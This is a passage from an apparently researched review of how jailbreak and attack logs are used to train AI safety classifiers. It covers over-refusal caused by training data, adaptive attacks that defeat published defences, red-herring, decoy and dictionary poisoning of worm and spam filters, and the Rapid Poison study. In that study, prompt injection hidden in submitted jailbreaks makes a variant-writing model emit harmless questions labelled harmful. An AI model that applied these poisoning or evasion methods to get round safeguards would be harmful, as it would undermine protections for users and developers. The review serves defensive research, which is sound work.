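### Refusal training and over-refusal

The experiments described so far trained a separate classifier. Attack logs can also improve a chat model's own refusals, but an influential example from 2024 shows that this can go badly wrong when the training data contains only harmful requests.

In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for jailbreak tactics. Using GPT-4, they identified about 105,000 instances and grouped them into 5,700 distinct tactics. A language model then combined several tactics at a time with harmful requests to create new jailbreaks, so the training set contained synthetic text based on real attackers' tactics.

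The resulting collection, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples of four types: harmful direct requests, harmful jailbreaks, and harmless lookalikes of each. A harmless lookalike of a jailbreak might have the same elaborate role-play and insistent tone but ask for something innocent.

The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 7B, on ordinary instructions plus different parts of the collection. The table shows results on test prompts kept out of training and, for direct requests, on a separate benchmark.

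| Safety data added | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes of jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests and their lookalikes | 57.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks and their lookalikes | 2.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Both harmful types, no lookalikes | 0.2% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

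The model trained without harmless lookalikes stopped almost every jailbreak, but it also refused more than half of the innocent prompts that resembled one. It had apparently learned to treat elaborate role-play as dangerous. Adding the lookalikes to the training data cut these refusals to 1.6% and let through only a few more jailbreaks.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can therefore arise without any attempt at sabotage. Every harmful example in this experiment had a correct label, but the model had seen that style of writing only in jailbreaks.

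Training models to refuse direct requests also did little to stop jailbreaks, and a fifth of direct requests still worked after training on jailbreaks. A developer who trained only on the jailbreaks in its logs could therefore leave the model vulnerable to direct requests.

The 1.7% figure comes from jailbreaks made by the same process as the training data. On a separate collection of jailbreak templates, training on all four types cut attack success from 66% to 14%. That is still a large improvement, and the 14% figure is probably a better guide to how the model would handle jailbreaks from other sources.

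A more recent method tries to avoid over-refusal by changing how the model learns. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of a model that already refuses a direct harmful request. One copy stays fixed and reads the direct request. The other reads the same request inside a jailbreak and writes an answer. Training moves the probability that the second copy gives to each word of that answer towards the probability that the first copy gives it. The second copy gradually learns to respond as if the jailbreak were not there.

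The older method has the fixed copy write refusals in advance, then trains the other copy to reproduce them. Before training, 32% to 38% of ordinary test jailbreaks succeeded against the three models in the study. After training, at most 1% succeeded with the new method and at most 4% with the older one.

The two methods had very different side effects. After the older kind of jailbreak training, one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, and it refused many more harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of its ability. Both versions of the model resisted attacks almost equally well, so a developer who measured only attack success would have missed these differences.

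Safety training can weaken a model against particular attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing an automated attack needs to succeed half the time. One type of attack never reached that success rate against the original version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, but did reach it against a version with additional safety training. The same training made the model harder to attack with other methods, and helped more with some subjects than others, so an average score could hide the new weakness.

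These percentages also depend on the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful, usually another language model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that the choice of judge changes how much a defence appears to help. Small differences between papers are therefore weak evidence that one defence works better than another.

### Which attacks are worth training on

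A developer with millions of logged conversations cannot study every attack, and the attacks that succeeded most often may not be the most useful to keep.

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten kinds of jailbreak by how often each succeeded against an undefended model, and again by how much safer the model became after being given examples of it. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model, yet its examples were the second most useful for improving safety, while examples of the most successful kind of attack ranked seventh in usefulness.

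This complicates the idea that successful attacks are the most useful examples for a defence. A failed attempt may contain a trick that would work with slightly different wording or for another request. But ten kinds of attack are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also put the examples in the model's prompt instead of retraining it on them, so a classifier trained on thousands of variants might benefit from different attacks.

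An attack's value also depends on what else is in the training set. If two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, adding the second teaches the model little. Zhou and colleagues measure each attack's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. An attack's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it, averaged over every order in which a developer could add the attacks. Calculating this exactly would require testing a defence on every possible combination of attacks, so they estimate it from a sample.

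They also found that choosing a small training set as a whole worked better than picking the attacks with the highest individual scores. One way to do this was to repeatedly add whichever attack helped most given those already chosen.

Attacks that developers generate themselves can also lack variety. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that generated attacks tend to produce similar harmful behaviour, which leaves a model unprepared for the range of behaviour that real jailbreaks produce. Their method alters the model's internal activity during training to make it misbehave in more diverse ways, and they report that this improves resistance to jailbreaks. Logged attacks have an advantage here because many different people wrote them. Proliferation could reduce that advantage if it fills most of the training set with a few popular tricks.

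### Attackers who adapt

The most serious doubt about all these results is whether they hold against attackers who know the defence and keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. They got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time.

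Three of the defences involved training a model on existing attacks. One had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of prompt injections, but the adapted attack raised it to 96%. Another, aimed at jailbreaks, failed every time. Separate classifiers did only slightly better, with attacks beating three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke the defence in every scenario.

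Nasr and colleagues conclude, as researchers studying image classifiers had before them, that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise well enough to stop someone who is looking for an attack that still works. Training on logged attacks leaves out the inner "max", the search for new attacks as the model changes. Only training that includes this search has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack included in the search.

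In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) trained a classifier that cut one attack's success rate from 75% to about 1% on variants not seen in training. An adaptive search still beat the classifier on 47 of 50 test items.

Han and colleagues tested their method against an adaptive attacker, a separate language model trained to attack each model and rewarded whenever it obtained a harmful answer. It succeeded about 97% of the time against the original models, but almost never against those trained with the new method. For the older method, the paper's results section reports an average attack success rate of 5%, but its abstract implies 13%.

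This is encouraging, but the attacker was a small, 7-billion-parameter model trained for a fixed number of rounds, and a defence that survives one adaptive attacker may still fail against a better one. Nasr and colleagues used both people and several kinds of automated search, and the people beat defences that the automated attacks did not.

However, Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that did not change during the attack. Their automated search could also see the confidence score of each classifier it attacked, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot. A real developer can notice hundreds of failed attempts, suspend the account and retrain the classifier before the attacker finishes. How much this helps against a skilled attacker is unknown because none of these experiments had the attacker and developer take turns responding to each other. In Anthropic's time-split test, the developer responded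 once, and the attackers did not adapt to that response.

Developers can make their own tests harder in the meantime. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving red-teamers advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a looser blocking threshold, to compensate for the extra time a real attacker may be willing to spend. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini models, also treats adaptive attacks as a problem that fixed defences have not solved. Its classifiers are designed to cope with very long prompts containing hundreds of harmful examples, an attack that became possible only when models could read that much text at once.

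### Misuse filters in late 2026

By late 2026, developers could block a known jailbreak quickly and very reliably, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5, but they still could not be confident of stopping a new one.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). According to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026), the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

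Anthropic had been able to retrain a classifier in under an hour since at least May 2025. Its decision suggests that fast repairs do not make up for filters that are too weak when a model is released, particularly as each new model can give a successful attacker more help. The announcement does not make clear whether the filters missed too many attacks or caught enough only by blocking too many legitimate users.

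Amodei also postponed the initial training of the company's next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from improving models' capabilities to projects that include alignment. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic's current models remain available, so attackers can keep testing the filters that protect those models.

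## Why correctly labelled attacks can still mislead a learner

Long before language-model safeguards existed, security researchers built defences that learned from captured attacks, mostly computer worms and spam. They soon found that an attacker could spoil the learning even when every label was correct. A label marks a whole message as an attack but doesn't identify which parts make it one. The attacker can fill the other parts with almost anything, and the learner has to work out what to ignore.

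A correctly labelled sample can therefore still be unsafe to learn from. The harm it does depends on how the learner decides which features matter, and some early systems were simple enough for researchers to calculate that harm.

### Signatures made from shared features

A worm is a program that spreads by breaking into one computer after another over a network. In the early 2000s, networks blocked worms with signatures, byte patterns that a filter looks for in incoming traffic. Experts usually wrote these by hand, hours or days after a worm appeared, so researchers tried to automate the work. The first automatic systems looked for a single byte string found in every copy of a worm. A polymorphic worm, which re-encodes itself each time it spreads, could defeat them.

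Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) pointed out in *Polygraph* that even a polymorphic worm can't change all of its bytes. To break into a server, it has to exploit a particular software flaw, which requires certain bytes. For example, a request may need the words "GET" and "Host:" to reach the faulty code, then part of a memory address to redirect the server to the worm's instructions. The researchers studied more than fifteen flaws and found that exploiting nearly all of them required some fixed content.

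In the Polygraph system, a separate detector first sorts traffic into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. The detector may be too slow or too inaccurate to block attacks itself, so it plays much the same role as the offline monitor in rapid response. Polygraph's simplest method finds every string of two or more bytes that appears in all the suspicious samples. These strings form a conjunction signature, and the filter blocks only requests that contain all of them.

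The signature for a simulated worm that attacked the Apache web server had nine strings. Eight were ordinary parts of a web request, and the ninth was a two-byte fragment of a memory address. The signature matched every test copy of the worm and only 0.0024% of ordinary requests.

Polygraph needed only three samples of a worm to learn a working signature. With two, it included strings that the pair happened to share, and the signature missed all other copies of the worm. A third sample removed these coincidences because random bytes rarely match across three samples. But an attacker can make irrelevant bytes match in as many samples as they like, and Newsome and colleagues warned of this "red herring" attack.

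### Red herrings

A year later, the same researchers, Newsome, Karp and Song, worked out in *Paragraph* (2006) how much damage red herrings could do. They assumed that the detector never made a mistake, so every sample in the suspicious pool was a real attack.

The attacker chooses $\alpha$ extra features that the attack doesn't need, such as particular bytes in its padding. Each copy of the worm carries each feature with probability $p$, independently of the others. The learner then builds a conjunction signature from $s$ copies.

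An extra feature enters the signature only if all $s$ samples carry it, which happens with probability $p^s$. The expected number of extra features in the signature is therefore

$$\sigma = \alpha p^s$$

The filter blocks a later copy only if that copy carries all $\sigma$ of them, which has probability $p^{\sigma}$. The expected share of later attacks that the filter misses is

$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\alpha p^s}$$

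This assumes the number of extra features always equals its average. The exact expectation, $1-(1-p^s(1-p))^{\alpha}$, is almost the same for the values used below.

Choosing $p$ involves a trade-off for the attacker. If $p$ is low, few extra features appear in every sample, so few enter the signature. If $p$ is very close to 1, many enter it, but later copies usually carry them all and the filter catches them. To find the best value, the attacker minimises the share of attacks that the filter catches, $p^{\alpha p^s}$. This is the same as minimising its logarithm, $\alpha p^s \ln p$, whose derivative is

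$$\frac{d}{dp}\left(\alpha p^s \ln p\right) = \alpha p^{s-1}(s\ln p + 1)$$

The derivative is zero when $\ln p = -1/s$, or $p = e^{-1/s}$. It is negative below that value and positive above it, so this $p$ gives the lowest catch rate and the highest miss rate. It also makes $p^s$ equal to $1/e$, so about 37% of the extra features enter the signature however many samples the learner has. Substituting it into the formula gives

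$$F_{\max}(s) = 1 - e^{-\alpha/(es)}$$

Suppose the attacker uses 400 extra features and the learner has 100 samples. The attacker's best $p$ is $e^{-1/100}$, or about 0.990, and about 147 of the extra features end up in the signature. A later copy contains 396 of the 400 features on average, but it contains all 147 in the signature with probability only 0.23, so the filter misses about 77% of attacks.

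| Training samples | Best $p$ for the attacker | Attacks missed at that $p$ | Attacks missed if $p$ stays at 0.990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 77% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 14% | 0.02% |

Ten times as much data cuts the miss rate from 77% to 14%, even against an attacker who adjusts $p$. An attacker who prepared for 100 samples and faces a learner with 1,000 gains almost nothing. But the formula depends only on the ratio of extra features to samples, so an attacker who expected 1,000 samples could restore the 77% miss rate by using 4,000 features.

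Adding extra features can take an attacker very little effort. Newsome and colleagues tested the attack with a real exploit that already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they turned into 400 two-byte features. They trained Polygraph on different numbers of samples and tested each signature on 1,000 new copies of the worm. The miss rates matched the formula.

A more patient attacker can do better by first putting all 400 features in every copy, so that they all enter the signature. The attacker then leaves one feature out, and every new copy gets through until the learner captures one and updates the signature. The attacker then leaves out another feature, and so on, so the learner must update the signature about 400 times before it works. Unlike the random version, this one requires the attacker to notice when a new signature is in use.

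The researchers also simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines, with every signature update reaching the whole network instantly. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected about 0.5% of the machines before Polygraph stopped it. Dropping one red herring at a time raised this to 33%, and a random version of the attack raised it to 30.5%.

These attacks work so well because Polygraph's conjunction signatures require every feature that the training samples share. Hamsa, a similar system, stops adding strings once a signature wrongly matches few enough innocent requests. When each of 400 extra features had a 0.995 probability of appearing in an attack, and the systems learned from 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of attacks and Polygraph missed 70%.

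Newsome and colleagues also recommended finding out what each part of an attack does. A defender can run a captured worm against a vulnerable server and see which bytes cause the break-in. The defender can then leave padding that has no effect out of the signature, no matter how many samples contain it.

### Learners that weigh the evidence

Polygraph also had a Bayes learner, which doesn't require an exact match. It scores each string by how much more common the string is in suspicious traffic than in innocuous traffic. It then combines the scores of the strings in a request and blocks the request if the result exceeds a threshold.

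Red herrings barely affect this learner. An attack that leaves out a few of them still contains the exploit's own strings, which may be enough to exceed the threshold. Polygraph sets that threshold using innocuous traffic, where the red herrings don't appear, so adding them to attacks doesn't raise the threshold.

The attacker can instead choose features that appear together in a small share of innocent traffic. Suppose ten such features appear together in 5% of innocent requests and hardly anywhere else. The attacker puts a random three of them in each attack. Each feature then appears in 30% of attacks and 5% of innocent requests, so the learner treats each one as multiplying the odds of an attack by six.

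An innocent request with all ten features gets a score of $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. An attack with three of them gets $6^3$, or 216, multiplied by the score of the exploit's own strings. The innocent request therefore scores higher than the attack unless those strings multiply the attack's score by more than $6^7$, or about 280,000. The learner must then either block 5% of innocent requests or let every attack through.

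More samples don't solve this problem, because new attacks contain the same mixture of features. But the attacker has to guess how common the features are in traffic they can't see. Newsome and colleagues calculated that the attack would work over a wide range of values, but they did not run it against a deployed filter.

They also explained that an attacker could avoid guessing by planting the extra features in harmless requests before finding a flaw to exploit, then using the same features in a worm later. *Polygraph* had suggested taking innocuous samples from traffic about a month old, so that the author of a new worm could not add its strings to the pool in time, but features planted early enough would already be there. A chatbot developer who collects harmless training examples from live conversations could face a similar problem.

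### Harmless samples that pass as attacks

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack that depends on wrong labels. Each time the worm tries to infect a machine, it also sends a decoy that can't break in but looks suspicious. For instance, a detector that suspects everything sent by a computer that has scanned the network would collect both the worm and the decoy.

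Polygraph was designed to cope with innocent traffic in its suspicious pool. It groups similar samples and writes a signature for each group, and in tests it had tolerated up to 80% accidental noise. The decoys disrupt this grouping because each shares some random strings with one copy of the worm but lacks the bytes the exploit needs. These strings are rarer in ordinary traffic than the exploit's own bytes, so Polygraph tends to pair each copy with its decoy instead of grouping the real copies together. The resulting signatures don't recognise later copies.

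The decoys can mislead the Bayes learner too. In one test, the researchers took two strings found in ordinary web requests, including "Firefox/0.10.1", and cut them into overlapping pieces nine characters long. They placed many of these pieces in each decoy. The learner scored each piece separately and added up the scores, so an innocent request containing one of the full strings was scored for every piece of that string. With one decoy per worm, the learner could not catch every worm without blocking nearly 12% of innocent requests.

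Perdisci and colleagues tested the combined attack on their own reconstruction of Polygraph. With one decoy per worm, which made half of the suspicious pool noise, all three of Polygraph's methods failed in the same trial 44% of the time with one set of strings and 20% of the time with another. With two decoys per worm, these rates rose to 62% and 85%.

A detector that checked whether each request had taken control of a server would exclude the decoys and stop this attack. Perdisci and colleagues doubted that such checks were practical for every kind of worm, because they require access to the machines under attack. Greater accuracy helps less against red herrings, because they travel inside real attacks, which even a perfect detector would put in the suspicious pool.

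Wrong labels also let an attacker turn a defence against the people it protects. Chung and Mok (2006) named this the allergy attack in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*. The attacker gets the system to write a signature that matches legitimate traffic, and the filter then blocks that traffic.

Researchers demonstrated this on Autograph, an earlier signature generator that collects traffic from computers that appear to be scanning a network. Two computers under their control first behaved like scanners, then repeatedly sent fragments of a normal request for a university web page. Autograph treated the fragments as part of a worm and wrote signatures for them. The researchers had copied the request from Internet Explorer, so any one of these signatures would have blocked that browser's users from reaching the page.

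Checking each new signature against normal traffic may not solve the problem. Autograph had a list of normal traffic blocks to exclude from signatures, and the researchers added the target requests to it. But Autograph divided a fragment differently from a complete request, which produced new blocks that were not on the list. With fragments of 80 to 160 bytes, the attack was very likely to work in one round. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok (2007) described two more attacks that checking against a collection of normal traffic could not stop if the traffic had certain common characteristics.

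### Making a spam filter useless

An attacker can also make a filter block legitimate messages even when every label is correct. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper imagines an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes on all its incoming email and correctly labels every attack email as spam. The attacker can write the body of an email but can't choose its label. Spammers who later targeted Gmail had more control, because they could report spam as legitimate.

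SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email. If $a$ is the share of spam that contains the word and $b$ is the share of legitimate email that contains it, the basic score is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 suggests spam and a score near 0 suggests a legitimate message. It adjusts the scores of rare words, then combines the most informative scores in an email to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure.

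In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that each contain tens of thousands of words. When a spam filter trains on these emails as spam, it raises the spam score of every word in them. The researchers tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, an online discussion network. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and misspellings that people use in real emails.

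When 101 attack emails based on the Usenet list were added to 10,000 untampered training emails, half of them spam, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages, but most users would have found the filter useless. Anyone who turned it off would see all the spam it used to block.

An invented example helps explain why 1% is enough. Suppose a word appears in 50 of the 5,000 legitimate emails and 5 of the 5,000 spam emails. Its basic score is 0.09, which is strong evidence that an email is legitimate. After the attack, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails and its score rises to 0.68. But a word that appears in 40% of legitimate emails and 10% of spam would rise only from 0.20 to 0.23. The attacker needs to outnumber only the relatively few clean emails that contain each uncommon word.

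However, the 1% figure counts messages, and these messages were very long. When the attacker sent 204 Usenet emails, or 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the clean emails combined. A limit on message length would make this attack much less efficient.

An attacker who wants to block a particular email can use a much shorter message. For example, a contractor could send spam containing the names of a competitor's company, products and staff. When the competitor's bid arrives, the filter may treat those names as signs of spam. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the bid contains, because the scores of correctly guessed words rise much more than the scores of the other words fall.

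Nelson and colleagues tested this targeted attack on 20 legitimate emails. With 5,000 clean training emails and 300 from the attacker, guessing 30% of the words in each target was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. Twenty emails are too few for a precise success rate, but enough to show that the attack is possible. The targeted attack is also harder to notice than the dictionary attack because most other emails still arrive normally. The researchers' check for rejecting damaging training emails caught every dictionary-attack email but failed against the targeted ones.

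### How many mistakes an attacker can force

The attacks on Polygraph and SpamBayes might have succeeded only because of weaknesses in those particular algorithms. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) asked how well any algorithm could do when learning from features an attacker can manipulate.

In one model, an attack's true signature is a fixed set of $n$ strings, and a sample is malicious exactly when it contains all of them. For each real string, the attacker can create a set of $r$ candidates, including the real one, that look equally plausible to the learner, so the learner has $r^n$ possible signatures to choose from. After each sample, the learner sees the correct label and can update its signature before the next one. The attacker knows which features the learner uses, but can't change the true signature or cause any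 wrong labels.

Under these assumptions, an attacker can force any deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) to make at least $n\log_2 r$ mistakes. Suppose there are five real strings ($n = 5$) with 16 candidates each ($r = 16$). The attacker sends a sample containing every candidate for four of the strings but only half the candidates for the fifth. The sample is malicious only if the real fifth string is in that half. In the worst case the learner guesses wrongly, and the correction rules out only eight of the 16 candidates. Identifying one string this way takes four mistakes, so the attacker can force 20 across all five.

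Making random choices can at best halve this number of mistakes on average. The Winnow algorithm is guaranteed to make at most about $n(\log r + \log n)$ mistakes, which is fairly close to the lower limit.

An attacker can force many more mistakes from a learner that can't tolerate one kind of error. If the learner must never block a harmless sample, it can block only when it is certain that a sample is an attack. The attacker can send real attacks that each leave out one candidate string. The learner has to let each attack through in case the missing string was essential, and each mistake rules out only one candidate. This can force $n(r-1)$ mistakes, or 75 in the example.

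An attacker can force far more mistakes from a learner that must never miss an attack. The attacker sends harmless samples containing one candidate for each of the five strings. The learner has to block every combination that might be the real one, and each false alarm rules out only one combination. The attacker can therefore cause $r^n-1$ false alarms, more than a million in the example.

Venkataraman and colleagues also found a more favourable case. In practice, a filter only has to be right about real attacks and the traffic that normally arrives, so it can misjudge strange harmless samples that nobody sends. Let $d$ be the largest share of the real strings that normally appear together in innocent traffic. For classifiers that add up weighted features, the lower limit on mistakes then falls to $\log_{1/d} r$. If $d$ is at most one half, the limit in the example is four mistakes instead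 of 20. Defences of this kind may therefore work when attacks look very different from normal traffic and the labels are accurate.

### From byte strings to language models

These studies tested much simpler learners than today's safety classifiers, so their miss rates can't be applied directly to those classifiers. But an attacker facing a language-model classifier still writes the samples, may know roughly how the developer trains on them, and can add details that the attack doesn't need. For example, an attacker who asks for a play in order to get instructions for making a toxic gas could set the play in a lighthouse, and the attack might work just as well.

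Language models can also learn the wrong features from correctly labelled attacks. Jiang and colleagues' model, for example, learned to refuse elaborate role-play even when it was harmless. Adding harmless prompts in the same style to the training data largely fixed this, but a developer has to know which styles to include.

The 77% miss rate is much less likely to carry over to a fine-tuned classifier because it came from a filter that requires every feature in the signature. A fine-tuned classifier combines many clues, more like Polygraph's Bayes learner, and would rarely miss an attack because one detail was missing. False alarms are a more plausible danger, since attacks on both the Bayes learner and SpamBayes made innocent text look suspicious. However, SpamBayes scored each word separately, while a language model can interpret a word in context. Training it on a list of 90,000 words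 labelled as harmful might therefore teach it only to block long lists of words.

A language model also starts with knowledge that Polygraph lacked. Polygraph couldn't tell padding from a memory address, but a language model has already learned a good deal about chemistry and theatre, which gives it a basis for weighting the instructions for the gas more heavily than the lighthouse. In terms of the 2008 theory, fewer features look as plausible as the real ones, so $r$ is smaller. This knowledge has some of the benefit of watching what a worm does to a server, but it is less reliable, because the server test directly shows which bytes caused the break-in, while a classifier relies on learned associations that further training can change.

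The theory's fixed signature has no clear equivalent in language. A worm can't replace the bytes that a software flaw requires, but a user can ask about toxic gas in another language, in a cipher or without naming the gas. The theory's lower limits on mistakes therefore don't prove that a language-model classifier must make a certain number of them. The classifier also lacks the worm learner's guarantee of eventually reaching the right answer, because developers change their rules and some jailbreaks go unnoticed. The guarantee requires a target that stays the same and a correction after every mistake.

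Proliferation further complicates the comparison because the formula for red herrings assumes that each sample carries the extra features independently, and 1,000 variants of one jailbreak are not independent. If the language model that writes them wrongly treats the lighthouse as essential to the jailbreak and keeps it in every variant, the classifier gets 1,000 examples linking lighthouses with harm. Huang and colleagues tested how far an attacker's submitted jailbreaks can steer proliferation.

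## Steering a safety classifier through submitted jailbreaks

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could corrupt a safety classifier just by submitting jailbreaks for the developer to find. They built a copy of the rapid response pipeline and played both the developer and the attacker. With 18 submissions, they produced one classifier that blocked almost every question about professional law and another that blocked almost every question mentioning ChatGPT. The team included researchers affiliated with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before publishing, they informed the developers they thought might be affected.

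### What the attacker could change

The attacker in these experiments could write jailbreaks but couldn't change the labels or the harmless half of the training set. Each altered jailbreak also had to stay harmful and keep its original goal.

A language model checked both conditions. It judged 97% of the poisoned jailbreaks harmful, compared with 90% of the untouched ones, and found that 88% of the poisoned and 89% of the untouched ones kept their original goal. A developer who screened submissions only for these two conditions would have accepted most of the poisoned ones. However, the judge read only the requests, not a chat model's answers to them, so these figures don't show that the poisoned jailbreaks worked as often as the untouched ones.

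The pipeline started with 900 jailbreaks, 300 from each of three automated methods. The attacker could tamper only with the 300 from one method, in which a language model keeps rewording a request until it works. Versions of Google's Gemini then generated variants of the jailbreaks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to write jailbreaks, while Google lets customers adjust Gemini's safety filters. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter classifier, on 3,000 of Gemini's variants and 3,000 harmless WildChat queries.

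The attack used prompt injection. Instructions hidden in a submitted jailbreak made Gemini write a harmless question of the attacker's choosing instead of a new variant of the jailbreak. The question inherited the submission's "harmful" label, so the classifier trained on wrongly labelled text even though the submission itself was labelled correctly. The attack differs from a worm's red herrings, which travelled inside real attacks.

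### How 18 submissions became 1% of the training set

The pipeline turned each set of 300 jailbreaks into 1,000 variants, so each jailbreak produced $\alpha = 1000/300 \approx 3.33$ variants on average. If the attacker submits $r$ jailbreaks and the training set has $N$ examples, the poisoning rate is

$$p = \frac{\alpha r}{N}$$

With 18 submissions and 6,000 examples, about 60 examples, or 1%, are poisoned. The exact number could be anywhere from 54 to 72, because the pipeline used some jailbreaks three times and others four. Prompt injection also sometimes failed, so the poisoning rates in the paper are upper limits. If it worked half the time, 18 submissions would produce about 30 poisoned examples, or 0.5%.

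Proliferation increased the number of the attacker's examples relative to the harmless ones, but it didn't raise the attacker's share of the jailbreaks. The attacker's 18 submissions were 2% of the 900 that the developer collected, and their variants were 2% of the 3,000 that Gemini wrote, because Gemini multiplied everyone's submissions about equally. Without proliferation, the training set would have had 900 jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless queries, and the 18 submissions would have made up just under 0.5% of it.

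An attacker gains far more when the developer has very few jailbreaks to start from, which is the situation rapid response is meant for. If each jailbreak is expanded into 1,000 variants, as in *Rapid Response*, one hostile submission could supply a sixth of a 6,000-example training set. Huang and colleagues write that a single crafted input expands into hundreds of poisoned examples. That could happen in a pipeline like the one in *Rapid Response*, but in their experiments each input became about three.

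A developer could instead multiply a rare jailbreak by copying it, as *Rapid Response* did for comparison. Copying would give the attacker just as many examples, but each would still be the jailbreak the developer collected, with a correct label. Only rewriting gives the attacker a chance to replace the jailbreak with harmless text. But without rewriting, the developer would lose a lot of protection.

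### Which harmless queries the classifier blocked

Huang and colleagues tried to make the classifier flag four kinds of harmless query: queries in a certain format, queries on a certain subject, queries containing a certain name, and ordinary queries in general. For formats and subjects, they used questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives false positive rates at a poisoning rate of 1%, except in the last row.

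| Target | Targeted queries flagged | Other harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice format | 100% | 22% of plain-text questions, 0–23% in other formats |
| JSON, a data format used by programs | 100% | 0–8% in other formats |
| Plain text | 91% | 0–2% in other formats |
| Professional law | 98% | 8–28% in international law, 0–10% in unrelated subjects |
| Average of five targeted subjects | 78% | 4.7% in other subjects |
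| The name "ChatGPT" | 95–98% | up to 19% of queries naming Claude |
| Ordinary queries (5% poisoning) | 39–50% | not applicable |

Rapid response without poisoning caused almost no false alarms on the exam questions and flagged 0.8% to 3.2% of ordinary queries. Poisoning therefore caused nearly all the false alarms on the exam questions and most of those on ordinary queries.

The poisoned examples in the format attacks came from MMLU, but the classifier also flagged 85% to 100% of questions in the targeted format from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It had learned to treat the format itself as a sign of harm. The multiple-choice attack also made the classifier flag more than a fifth of plain-text questions, although Huang and colleagues describe the spillover between formats as minimal, which is true of most pairs.

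The results varied more by subject. The false positive rate was 98% for professional law and 96% for econometrics, but 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high-school biology. The econometrics attack also raised false positives in other quantitative subjects.

How much an attack on one product's name spills over to others varies between experiments. In one, the classifier flagged 95% of queries that mentioned ChatGPT and fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. In another, it flagged 98% of the ChatGPT queries and 19% of the Claude ones. Spillover was much worse when the classifier learned from smaller batches. With those batches, after an attack on Gemini's name, it also flagged 47% of queries about Claude and 56% of those about ChatGPT. The developer chooses the batch size, so an attacker may be able to hit a target but not control what else gets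 blocked. A language model wrote the test queries, which are less varied than real questions about these products.

The paper's introduction reports a false positive rate of up to 88% on ordinary queries at 1% poisoning, while the results for four collections of harmless prompts show rates of 39% to 50% at 5%. The two may describe different versions of the attack, since the researchers changed their method after finding that it weakened at low poisoning rates. The lower figures are safer to rely on because the paper gives a matching result for the unpoisoned classifier. When the researchers targeted programming tasks in a separate test, the classifier flagged all of them and none of the WildChat queries.

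Sixty bad examples could outweigh 3,000 good ones because they probably have to outnumber only the harmless ones that share the targeted feature, as with the uncommon words in the spam filter. If ten of the 3,000 WildChat queries were about law and the attacker added 60 legal questions labelled harmful, six out of every seven legal questions in the training set would be labelled harmful. This would also help explain why ordinary queries were harder to target, since the training set contained thousands of them with the correct label. Even so, the classifier flagged at least 39% of these queries after 5% poisoning.

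At a poisoning rate of 1%, the researchers also made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests.

### Who gains from false alarms

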